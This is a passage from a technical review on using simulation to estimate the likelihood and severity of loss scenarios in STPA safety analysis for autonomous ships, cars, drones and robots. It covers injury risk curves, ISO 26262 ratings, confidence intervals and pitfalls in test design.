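The ships kept a safe distance over most of the range, but came closer when the other ship was fast and its angle was small. In these runs, the autonomous ship perceived the other ship's angle without error. When Nakashima added random errors to the angle, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ships came within 100 metres of each other in several runs with angles below 90 degrees. Nakashima proposes treating these situations as outside the ship's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to handle) and having a human supervise or take over.

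The lower 0.5 percentile describes the prediction for one combination of speed and angle, not the chance of an accident. Suppose the predicted distance is 160 metres. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 20 metres, because the lower limit is then about 108 metres, but fails if the standard deviation is 25 metres, because the limit drops to about 95 metres. More simulations near that point could reduce the standard deviation and turn the failure into a pass without any change to the ship.

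The percentile also does not account for how often ships meet in this way. All the simulated encounters began on a collision course, while most real encounters do not. The settings were spread evenly instead of following real traffic, so the share of the 200 runs that came too close would not be a probability for a voyage either. Ships can also violate the criterion without colliding, for example by passing 90 metres apart.

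Arab and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that finds a truck blocking a T-junction. In 1,880 simulations covering a range of speeds, times to collision and levels of road friction, emergency steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases. This percentage needs the same care, because it would probably have been lower if they had included more cases with very little time to react, even though the car would have been just as safe.

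Nakashima's simulation also keeps the detection distance fixed while varying two other quantities, even though late detection was the cause in the original loss scenario. The results therefore show which encounters are difficult at that distance, but not how much detection could be delayed before an encounter became dangerous. The simulator also assumes that both ships are autonomous and know each other's intentions, so an encounter with an ordinary ship could go differently.

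A surrogate can also be wrong between the tested points if the real results change more abruptly than the Gaussian process assumes. In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) address this problem for self-driving software by proving safety properties of a surrogate and showing that these properties also hold for the original system with a stated probability. Their method divides the range of conditions into safe regions, with different levels of guarantee, and unsafe regions, with confirmed examples of failure. They certified five traffic scenarios as safe for the Interfuser driving system and found three problems that ordinary testing would be unlikely to detect.

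### Simulation as a search for scenarios

Some researchers use simulation mainly to find loss scenarios. In *STPA-RL*, Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024) use reinforcement learning to help with an STPA analysis of an ordinary system, the screen doors on a railway platform. STPA-RL has a different purpose from RL-STPA, despite the similar name.

In the model, the system's state consists of the door's position (four values), the train's motion (three) and whether an obstacle is present (two). With two possible actions, "open" and "close", there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of state and action, half of them hazardous. A learning program controls the door and earns a reward for each safe action. When it chooses a hazardous action, the simulation stores the sequence of states and actions that led there.

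Chang and colleagues grouped these sequences into 38 loss scenarios. In one, the door has just opened fully and the train becomes ready to leave, but the program sends "open" again instead of "close". The most frequent hazard, at 38% of the total, was a door left open as the train prepared to depart. This would have been hard to predict from the list of combinations, where the most common hazard is a door closing on a person or object.

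The 38% is a share of the mistakes made by the learning program, which nobody plans to install on a platform. With the door fully open, the train ready and no obstacle present, the program chose the dangerous action 52% of the time after training. A properly written door controller would close the door every time. The frequencies also depend on how often the modellers made obstacles appear, and on a rule that counts an action under only one hazard when it meets the conditions for two.

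The sequences show the events before a wrong command, but don't explain why a real controller would send it. An engineer could use them as a checklist of situations to examine, then look for causes such as a late signal from the train.

In *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023), Innes, Ireland and colleagues look for causes by testing the assumptions behind a design. Their example is a car that locks its doors while it is moving and unlocks them when it stops. The controller detects movement from pulses sent by the turning wheels. Innes and colleagues wrote a formal proof that the doors are locked whenever the car is moving, and found that it depends on three assumptions. Two of them fail only if a signal fails. The third is that the wheels turn if and only if the car is moving.

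They then used the driving simulator CARLA to look for realistic conditions that would break this assumption. They identified eight relevant quantities, including speed, tyre friction and engine speed. The assumption failed when the car was moving and road friction dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. The car skidded with its wheels stopped, so the controller would unlock the doors while the car was still moving. No component had failed, as in the earlier example of an aircraft sliding on a locked wheel.

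Innes and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept, and they had to match the terms of the proof to the simulator's settings by hand. The method does not produce a probability, but it shows that estimating one would require measuring how often cars skid with locked wheels on roads that slippery.

*Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (Canny, 2026) demonstrates a simpler search with an invented helicopter. The pilot permits a smoother flight mode, which starts after a five-second delay, and a simulated gust of wind during the delay leads to poor handling. A single run is enough to show that the scenario deserves attention, but its likelihood would depend on how often pilots use the mode and how often a gust arrives during the delay.

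All these searches begin with conditions someone thought to include. Wallner, Gran and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Test Scenarios for Simulated Safety Demonstration using STPA and CAST*, suggest also running tests in conditions that the analysts believe are safe. If something goes wrong there, investigators look for the causes with CAST, an accident analysis method based on the same model as STPA, and use the findings to improve the design.

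They illustrate the process with a hypothetical accident involving an uncrewed vessel that follows a tethered underwater robot. A poor connection delays a warning to slow down, the human operator reacts too late, and the vessel pulls the robot off course. The investigation shows that the robot obeys the operator's speed command even when the vessel has set a lower limit. If analysts had estimated likelihoods only for the scenarios on their original list, their total would have omitted this conflict.

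## How severity is measured

A failure count weights every failure equally, whether the vehicle brushed a branch or hit a person. In ordinary STPA, analysts judge a scenario's severity by the loss it could lead to. With recorded trajectories, they can measure how severe each run actually was.

### Severity passed down from the loss

In a chemical-process example published by Japan's IPA, the unsafe control action (UCA) "computer closes water valve while catalyst open" is labeled H-1, which links it to a hazard. The label is the same whether the valve stays closed for a second or an hour. If H-1 can lead to a death, every scenario behind that UCA gets the top severity rating.

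Senczyszyn and colleagues keep this worst-case rule for their drone and assume that any UCA will lead to its hazard. Under the rule, all potentially fatal scenarios get the same severity rating, even when a measure would reduce the harm an accident causes. Cutting the driverless pod's speed from 5 to 2 metres per second would make a collision with a pedestrian much less dangerous, but the linked loss would still be "death or serious injury".

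### The risk classes of ISO 26262

Car makers have a finer scheme in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers combine a hazard with a driving situation to form a "hazardous event", which they rate on three scales.

| Factor | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could people be hurt? | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |
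| Exposure | How often is the vehicle in this situation? | E0 (almost never) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | Could the driver or other people prevent the harm? | C0 (easily) to C3 (hardly or not at all) |

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how strict the development process must be. The standard uses a lookup table, but if no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For a lower total, ordinary quality management is enough.

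In HARA, exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where a steering failure would matter. It is easily confused with the likelihood of the failure itself, which HARA does not estimate.

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, combined STPA with HARA for a fully automated vehicle at the car supplier Continental. They used STPA to list accidents and hazards, rated the hazards with HARA, and then returned to STPA to find the UCAs and their causes. They found 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 UCAs and 129 unsafe scenarios. They rated one hazardous event, in which the vehicle loses control of its steering on a highway, as S3, E3 and C3. These ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

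The vehicle has no driver to take over, so Abdulkhaleq and colleagues gave every hazardous event the worst controllability rating. That is reasonable, but it means that events can differ only in severity and exposure. Exposure depends on the operational profile. For an automated truck that spends all day on highways, the same steering failure would presumably rate E4, which would raise it to ASIL D.

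Each UCA also still takes its rating from the hazard it is linked to. In one UCA, the driving software sends no valid trajectory while the vehicle is going too fast on a highway. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues link this to the steering hazard, which they had rated before writing the UCA. The rating is therefore the same whether the trajectory is missing for a tenth of a second or for ten seconds. NHTSA (2018), the US road safety agency, also used STPA within the ISO 26262 process, for an automated lane-centring system. Its analysis produced only five vehicle-level safety goals, which means that many different causes must share a goal.

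### Measures taken from a trajectory

A trajectory records where everything was and how fast it was moving, so an analyst can calculate how close a run came to an accident. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) lists more than 30 such measures. The table covers five measures used for drones and road vehicles. The first two examples use a drone that passes 0.125 metres from a tree when the required separation is 0.25 metres. The others use a car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second, which gives a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

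| Measure | Formula | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Smallest gap during the run | 0.125 m | Closeness |
| RL-STPA penalty | −5 × (required gap − gap) / required gap | −5 × 0.125 / 0.25 = −2.5 | Closeness |
| Time to collision | Gap / closing speed | 20 / 10 = 2 s | Closeness |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | Closing speed² / (2 × gap) | 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s² | Closeness |
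| Squared relative speed at impact | (Difference in velocity)² | 10² = 100 m²/s² if the car does not brake | Harm, roughly |

The RL-STPA penalty reaches −5 when the drone touches the tree, whether the drone is drifting or flying at its top speed of 15 metres per second. If the penalties add up over time steps, as rewards normally do in reinforcement learning, a near miss can also score worse than a collision. A drone that spends ten steps 0.2 metres from a tree collects −10, while one that hits the tree and stops after a single step at zero distance collects −5 for that step.

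Senczyszyn and colleagues calculate the penalty from the drone's own lidar reading. If the lidar misses the tree, the drone can crash without any penalty. Using the true distance from the simulator would be safer when the test involves sensor faults. The formula also has to apply only within the required gap, because at 0.5 metres it would give the drone a reward of 5.

Time to collision goes back to work by Hayward in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The simple form above, which *AuthSim* (2025) also uses, assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. Time to collision is defined only for vehicles on a collision course, so two cars that pass 10 centimetres apart may never register as a danger. Users also have to choose a threshold below which a situation counts as critical.

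Required deceleration can distinguish between situations with the same time to collision. A car closing at 1 m/s from 2 metres away and a car closing at 20 m/s from 40 metres away are both two seconds from a collision, but the slow car needs to brake at only 0.25 m/s², while the fast one needs 5 m/s², which may be impossible on a wet road. Engineers can compare the required deceleration directly with what the brakes can achieve.

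Both measures describe the danger before a crash but give little information about the crash itself. Suppose the car behind the van brakes at 2 m/s² instead of the 2.5 m/s² it needs. Its squared closing speed falls from 100 to 100 − 2 × 2 × 20 = 20, so it hits the van at about 4.5 m/s. If it does not brake, it hits at 10 m/s. Both runs start with the same time to collision and required deceleration, and both end with a closest distance of zero. Only the impact speed differs, and the crash without braking has five times the energy of the other.

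*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated truck collisions by squared relative speed. Squaring makes sense because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, but the score leaves out the vehicles' masses and who is inside or in front of them.

### From a change of speed to an injury

An injury risk curve gives the probability of an injury from a physical measure of the crash, usually delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. Researchers fit these curves to records of real crashes. They grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury, so "MAIS 3+" means that the worst injury is serious or worse.

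Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to US crashes from 2010 to 2015. For an occupant in a frontal crash with a delta-v of *D* miles per hour, the probability of a MAIS 3+ injury is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9774 − 0.1620*D*)).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a stationary 3,000 kg van at 45 mph. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) divides the impact speed between the vehicles according to their masses:

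delta-v of the car = 45 × 3,000 / 4,500 = 30 mph

delta-v of the van = 45 × 1,500 / 4,500 = 15 mph

At 30 mph, Wang's frontal curve puts the car occupant's risk of a serious or worse injury at 10.7%, and the corresponding rear-end curve puts the van occupant's at about 0.5%. The car's occupant has more than 20 times the risk of the van's occupant, even though the squared relative speed is the same for both.

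The result can also be converted into an ISO 26262 severity class. The standard's guidance assigns S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or higher exceeds 10%, and S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury exceeds 10%. On Wang's frontal curves, S2 starts at a delta-v of about 30 mph and S3 at about 42 mph. The class for "brakes too late" can therefore depend on how late the car brakes, which a rating passed down from the loss cannot show.

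*EPSM* (2025), a method for assessing a vehicle's perception system, also scores injury severity and closeness to a collision separately before combining them. It gives a severity score of 0.8 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, only if a crash is at least 50% likely to be fatal. This seems too lenient for a safety assessment, because a crash with a 40% chance of killing someone would score below 0.8.

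Wang's curves also have limits. The database covers only crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, so it leaves out many mild ones. It records injuries only for people in vehicles up to ten years old, and it lacks a delta-v for many cases. The frontal curve for any injury at all gives an 18% chance at a delta-v of zero, which cannot be right. For a failure mode made up mostly of gentle bumps, this error can add up to a large overestimate of injuries.

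Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, point out a problem with the rear-end curves. Above about 85 km/h, the curves give a higher probability of a moderate or worse injury than of any injury. They use the any-injury curve only below that speed.

A curve for people in cars can't be used to estimate injury risk for people outside them. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2025) used 202 crashes to estimate a pedestrian's risk based on impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues used German crash data to develop curves for cyclists hit from almost any direction. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk* draws on 2,499 collisions and finds that the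 rider's age significantly affects the risk.

A severity percentage also depends on which people are counted. One of the curves in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) puts the chance of a severe or fatal injury above 20% at an impact speed of only 20 km/h. The data behind it divide crashes into slight injuries and severe or fatal ones, with no category for unhurt people. The curve therefore seems to give the chance that an injury is severe or fatal, which is higher than the chance that a collision causes such an injury.

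### Moving from a hazard to a loss

The same hazard can end in a near miss, a dented door or a death. Arab and colleagues argue that neither STPA nor HARA models how a vehicle gets from the hazard to one of these outcomes. In their April 2026 framework for emergency evasive manoeuvres, they use both methods to identify hazards, losses and UCAs, then add a model with six states:

1. The car is driving normally.
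2. It has detected a hazard and is assessing the risk.
3. A collision is imminent, and the car chooses a manoeuvre.
4. The manoeuvre has worked, and the car returns to normal driving.
5. The manoeuvre has failed.
6. The car responds to the accident, for example by alerting the emergency services.

The severity scale runs from L1, a dissatisfied customer, to L7, a death. In state three, the car looks for the manoeuvre that reduces the loss most, which may be a glancing collision instead of a head-on one. This approach counts a milder accident as an improvement, which ordinary STPA does not.

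Arab and colleagues tested the idea on the truck blocking a T-junction. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road, emergency braking alone avoided 45% of collisions and evasive steering avoided 81%. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h with braking to 9.0 km/h with the best steering strategy, which they describe as a reduction of about 75% in impact energy.

That figure depends on what the averages include. Arab and colleagues define the measure as the speed of unavoidable collisions, but they also describe the remaining collisions as high-energy, and a 9 km/h collision is not high-energy. The averages probably count each avoided collision as zero. In that case, the remaining collisions averaged 18.9 / 0.55 ≈ 34 km/h with braking and 9.0 / 0.19 ≈ 47 km/h with steering. Steering would have left fewer but faster crashes, presumably because it prevented the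 milder ones. If every crash had happened at the average speed for its maneuver, the mean energy per run would have been only about a third lower with steering than with braking.

They also report that steering reduced the loss by 4.73 levels on average, compared with 3.29 for braking. Averaging levels treats each step as equal, so turning a death into an injury (L7 to L6) counts the same as turning minor property damage into a dissatisfied customer (L2 to L1). It would be better to average impact speeds or injury probabilities.

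The car could soften an unavoidable collision in only 22 of the 1,165 combinations. At this junction, a car with room to brake usually also had room to steer past, so most runs ended in either no collision or a hard one. The state model led the testers to look for the intermediate outcome, a softened collision, but it did not produce these numbers.

### Worst case, average and expected harm

Once each run has a severity, an analyst has to combine the severities into a score for each failure mode. The method used to combine them can change which failure mode gets fixed first. Suppose a delivery robot has two failure modes in 1,000 simulated runs, and harm is measured by squared impact speed.

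- **Late braking** causes 100 collisions, 99 at 2 metres per second and one at 12.
- **No braking** causes 5 collisions, all at 8 metres per second.

| Score | Late braking | No braking | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 12² = 144 | 8² = 64 | Late braking |
| Average per collision | (99 × 4 + 144) / 100 = 5.4 | 64 | No braking |
| Likelihood-weighted, per run | 0.100 × 5.4 = 0.54 | 0.005 × 64 = 0.32 | Late braking |

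If the robot failed to brake in 10 runs instead of 5, the likelihood-weighted score for that mode would double to 0.64, and the mode would rank first. The worst-case and average scores would not change, because neither depends on how often the failure happens.

The worst case is the closest to STPA's reasoning and suits cases where a single severe accident would be unacceptable. But it rests on one run out of 100, and a longer simulation might produce a worse one. The likelihood-weighted score, also called expected harm, is the right measure for estimating total damage over many runs, but it can hide a rare catastrophe among many minor collisions. In this example, the 99 slow collisions contribute almost three times as much to the late-braking score as the fast one. The average per collision measures how bad a failure is when it happens, but is a poor guide to priorities on its own.

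### When one condition raises both

Multiplying likelihood by severity works only if both numbers describe the same events. The conditions that cause failures often also make them more severe. Strong wind can push a drone towards a tree and make it hit faster. Higher speed made collisions harder to avoid in Arab and colleagues' simulations, and it also makes them more severe. Steering avoided more than 90% of collisions at 30 to 36 km/h but only about 35% at 72 km/h, where a car has four times the kinetic energy it has at 36 km/h.

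Suppose a drone's record looks like this, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Wind | Share of flights | Chance of hitting a tree | Average harm per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 1% | 1 |
| Strong | 10% | 50% | 10 |

The expected harm per flight is

(0.9 × 0.01 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.509.

Suppose one team estimates the likelihood and another the severity. The first correctly finds that the drone hits a tree on 5.9% of flights. The second averages the harm over the usual weather and gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Multiplying their answers gives about 0.11, less than a quarter of the true figure. The error arises because the second team weighted the harm by how often each wind condition occurs, although most hits happen in strong wind. Weighting it by the share of hits in each condition gives an average harm of about 8.6 and the correct product.

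Multiplying separate averages can also exaggerate the harm. For example, heavy traffic may cause more collisions but slow everyone down.

Rating each condition separately avoids the problem, and ISO 26262 does this to some extent by rating a hazard in a particular driving situation. With simulated trajectories, the analyst can add up the harm from every run, counting successful runs as zero, and divide by the number of runs. This gives the expected harm per run without multiplying averages, as long as each wind speed appears in the simulation as often as it will in service.

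## What a finite number of runs can show

The failure-mode scores in the drone study are based on small counts, which limits their reliability. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe 20 flights in calm air and 20 in medium wind. They do not give the number at the other wind speeds, but all their success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 flights at each. If so, the drone failed on 0, 0, 1, 9 and 12 flights as the wind rose from calm to 18 metres per second. Another 20 flights at each speed would probably have given different counts.

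### Confidence intervals for the drone

Suppose that every flight at one wind speed has the same failure probability *p*, and that one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* flights is then

P(*k* failures) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

The observed share *k*/*n* is the natural estimate of *p*, but many other values of *p* could have produced the same count. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the values that fit the count reasonably well. Its lower limit is the failure probability at which *k* or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the probability at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

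For nine failures in 20 flights, these limits are 23.1% and 68.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. If none of the 20 flights fails, the lower limit is zero and the whole 5% error allowance can go to the upper limit. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 13.9%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this one-sided limit, which also works when there have been some failures.

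| Wind (m/s) | Failures in 20 flights | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 14% (one-sided) |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 14% (one-sided) |
| 4.5 | 1 | 5% | 0.1 to 25% |
| 9 | 9 | 45% | 23 to 68% |
| 18 | 12 | 60% | 36 to 81% |

These intervals further weaken the claim that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. One failure in 20 flights is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from one tree in 800 to one tree in four. On a flight past ten trees, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% at the observed rate, but could be anywhere from about 1% to 94%. Combining the three gentlest conditions gives one failure in 60 flights, which is still consistent with an average failure rate of up to 9%.

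The drone fails more often at 9 metres per second than at 4.5. The two intervals overlap slightly, but comparing the counts directly is a more sensitive test. If the ten failures had fallen at random among the 40 flights at these two speeds, a split at least as uneven as one and nine would occur less than 1% of the time.

Whether heavy wind causes more failures than medium wind is much less certain. If the 21 failures in these two winds had fallen at random among their 40 flights, the two counts would differ by three or more about 53% of the time. Heavy wind is probably worse because it pushes the drone harder, but the counts add almost no evidence for this.

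Robotics papers often use the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually a little narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot controllers automatically, bases its success rates on ten trials and lists the Wilson interval for every possible result. With eight successes in ten trials, the interval for the true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. Even with ten successes, its lower end is only 72%, or 69% by the Clopper-Pearson method. For some true success rates, 95% Wilson intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is the safer choice for a safety claim.

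### How many clean runs a claim needs

A team can also work backwards and ask how many failure-free runs would support a given claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, it needs enough runs that a controller with rate *p* would get through them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the drone's 20 calm flights, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 13.9%.

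| Failure rate | Clean runs needed to claim a lower rate | Runs needed to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 100 million |

The last column is for a team that wants to measure a rate and not only put a limit on it. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give the relative variance of a simple count over *N* runs as (1 − *p*)/(*pN*). The typical relative error is the square root of this:

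relative error = √[(1 − *p*) / (*pN*)].

To estimate a failure rate *p* with a typical error of 10% of the rate, the team needs *N* = 100(1 − *p*)/*p* runs, enough to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. With a 5% failure rate and only 20 runs, the typical error is 97% of the rate. If each simulated flight takes a second, 3 million flights take 35 days and 100 million take more than three years, so engineers look for methods that need fewer runs.

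A good controller may still fail during testing. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 500 runs fails one-fifth as often as a 1% claim allows, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

Trying many different scenarios once each is not a substitute for these numbers. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that coverage measures which conditions a team has tried, not the probability of failure in service. If Khastgir's driverless pod passed each of its 3,000-plus test scenarios once, the 0.1% claim that 2,995 clean runs support would apply only to an average that counts every scenario equally, however often the pod meets it in service. The pod would also have an even chance of passing a single run of a scenario that it fails half the time.

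Real robots allow far fewer runs than simulators. According to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tests usually have 10 to 60 runs per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, calculates that a margin of error of ten percentage points either way requires about 100 real runs. Comparisons require more runs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 runs of each controller. By the same calculation, distinguishing the drone's 55% in medium wind from its 40% in heavy wind would take about 173 flights at each wind speed.

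*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes supplementing a small number of real runs with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that a method of this kind reduces the number of real runs needed by at most a quarter, even when simulated and real results agree closely, and not at all when they are almost unrelated.

### Rates for each failure mode

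STPA users want a rate for each loss scenario, so they have to divide a small number of failures into even smaller groups. In the earlier made-up breakdown of the drone's nine failures in medium wind, six came from turning too weakly, two from turning too late and one from not turning at all. The table combines the last two groups.

| Failures counted | Number in 20 flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
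| All | 9 | 23 to 68% |
| Turned too weakly | 6 | 12 to 54% |
| Turned too late or not at all | 3 | 3 to 38% |

The upper limit is three times the lower one for all failures together, almost five times for weak turns, and about twelve times for late or missing turns. There are too few failures to establish which group is larger, because nine tosses of a fair coin split six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would establish it. With 60 weak turns and 30 late or missing ones in 200 flights, the intervals would be about 24 to 37% and 10 to 21%.

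Severity scores are even less certain when they depend on a few bad runs. In the earlier delivery-robot example, one of the 1,000 runs had a late-braking collision at 12 metres per second. The true rate of such collisions could be from about 0.003% to 0.56% per run. At the upper end, they would add 0.80 to the expected harm per run, which is more than the whole late-braking score of 0.54.

Each interval has its own chance of being wrong, so the more intervals a team calculates, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true rate. With ten 95% intervals and independent errors, that chance can reach 40%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of intervals, and it works even when the errors are related. For the drone's four UCAs, each interval could have only a 1.25% chance of error. The upper limit for a UCA that never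 appeared in 20 flights would then rise from 13.9% to 19.7%.

The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of failure modes. Showing that one particular mode has a rate below 1% takes 299 runs in which it does not appear, and showing this for 100 modes at once takes 757. If the runs produce no failures of any kind, the team doesn't need to correct for the number of modes, because an upper limit on the total failure rate also applies to each mode.

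The correction is especially important when a team looks at the results before deciding which mode to worry about. Suppose there are 20 independent failure modes, each with a true rate of 1%. In 20 runs, there is about a 29% chance that at least one mode appears twice or more. The team would estimate that mode's rate at 10% or higher and might spend its budget on a mode no more common than the others. A fresh set of runs for the suspected mode would correct the mistake.

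### Modes that have not appeared yet

A list of observed failure modes leaves out those that have not happened yet. Comparing two STPA teams' lists gives only a rough number of missing scenarios. With simulated runs, an analyst can estimate their likelihood directly, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next run shows a new mode ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / number of runs.

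This estimate comes from treating each run in turn as if it had been the last. If the drone's one flight with a missing turn had come last, it would have shown a new failure mode. None of the other 19 flights would have, because each was either a success or a kind of failure that appears elsewhere in the set. The estimated chance that the next flight will show a new failure mode is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

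The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the failures. An analyst who records the cause of each failure in detail might find nine different causes and count each as a separate mode. The same flights would then give an estimate of 9/20, or 45%. Both estimates can be reasonable, because a new cause is more likely to turn up than a new type of UCA. The analyst should therefore define a mode before counting.

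With so few runs, the estimate is also rough. If every mode has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though unseen modes may remain. A more cautious method is to fix the list of modes, then make new runs and count those that show an unlisted mode. This count is binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson limits apply. If 299 new runs show no unlisted mode, the chance of one is below 1% per run with 95% confidence. The runs used to compile the list cannot be included in this count.

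Neither method can detect a failure that the simulator cannot produce, such as one caused by a lidar delay that nobody has modelled. An STPA analyst can still find the delay by reasoning about the control loop, and a programmer can then add it to the simulator.

### Correlated runs

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent. In an extreme case, a controller with no randomness that starts from the same point and passes the same tree in still air will repeat the same flight every time, so 20 successes provide no more evidence than one. *Physical AI* warns that tests on real robots can also be dependent, because of a shared setup, the same operator or continuous operation.

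Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this matters using a model with one extra number, λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(*n* − 1).

If λ equals *p*, the runs are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. A drone with a failure rate of 13.9% then has a 5% chance of completing 20 clean flights, which is why 13.9% was the limit for calm air. If λ is 80%, the chance rises to 46%, because failures then come in clusters and a short test can easily fall between them. In that case, 20 clean flights no longer rule out a failure rate of 13.9%.

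A common approximation treats grouped runs as a smaller number of independent runs, dividing their number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose a team simulates 300 flights, ten in each of 30 forests, with a correlation of 0.3. These count as 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81 independent flights. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on the failure probability, instead of the 1% it would give for 300 independent flights.

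The best remedy in a simulator is to generate a new forest, starting position and wind pattern for every run, which usually takes little effort. On real hardware, new setups take time, so the team can instead count each setup as one trial, however many runs it includes. If the team flew ten times in each of thirty forests without a failure, it could then conclude only that fewer than about 10% of forests would cause a failure in ten flights.

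In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues assume that every trial starts from an independently drawn position, but they tested a towel-folding robot from five positions, ten times each. The result is good evidence of how the robot performs from those five positions and weaker evidence of how it performs from others.

### Retraining between tests

Developers usually respond to failures by retraining the network, which changes the controller they are testing. Retraining can damage behaviour that used to be reliable, so successes in earlier runs do not automatically count as evidence for the new version. If the drone's success rates before and after retraining (55% and 95%) each come from 20 flights, luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the new network's true failure rate could still be as high as 25%, and the old network's clean record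 in calm air does not show that the new one is reliable there.

Testing one version after another also makes it more likely that a poor controller will pass. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If a team tests up to five such versions and releases the first one to pass, it has a 22% chance of releasing one with the false claim that its failure rate is below 1%. Choosing the best-performing of several saved versions of a network causes the same problem.

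The straightforward remedy is to stop changing the network and then test it on new runs that were not used to train or select it. Every later change then requires a complete new test. Reliability growth models are an alternative that needs less testing, because they project the trend in failures from one version of a program to the next. Zhao and colleagues warn that such models can occasionally be seriously wrong, even for a system on which they usually work well, and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

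### Stopping when the results look good

A team that checks its results as they arrive may be tempted to stop when they look good or to keep going after a failure. Suppose it plans 299 failure-free runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and one run fails. Standard tables allow one failure in 473 runs, so the team adds 174 more, all without failure. Either plan alone would wrongly approve a controller with a 1% failure rate 5% of the time. Switching from the first plan to the second after a failure raises that chance to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

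Snyder, Hancock and colleagues found the same problem when comparing two robot controllers. A standard test, designed for a fixed number of trials, produced too many false discoveries when they applied it after every trial. Their alternative, a sequential test called STEP, spreads the permitted error over every point at which the team could stop, up to a maximum number of trials chosen in advance.

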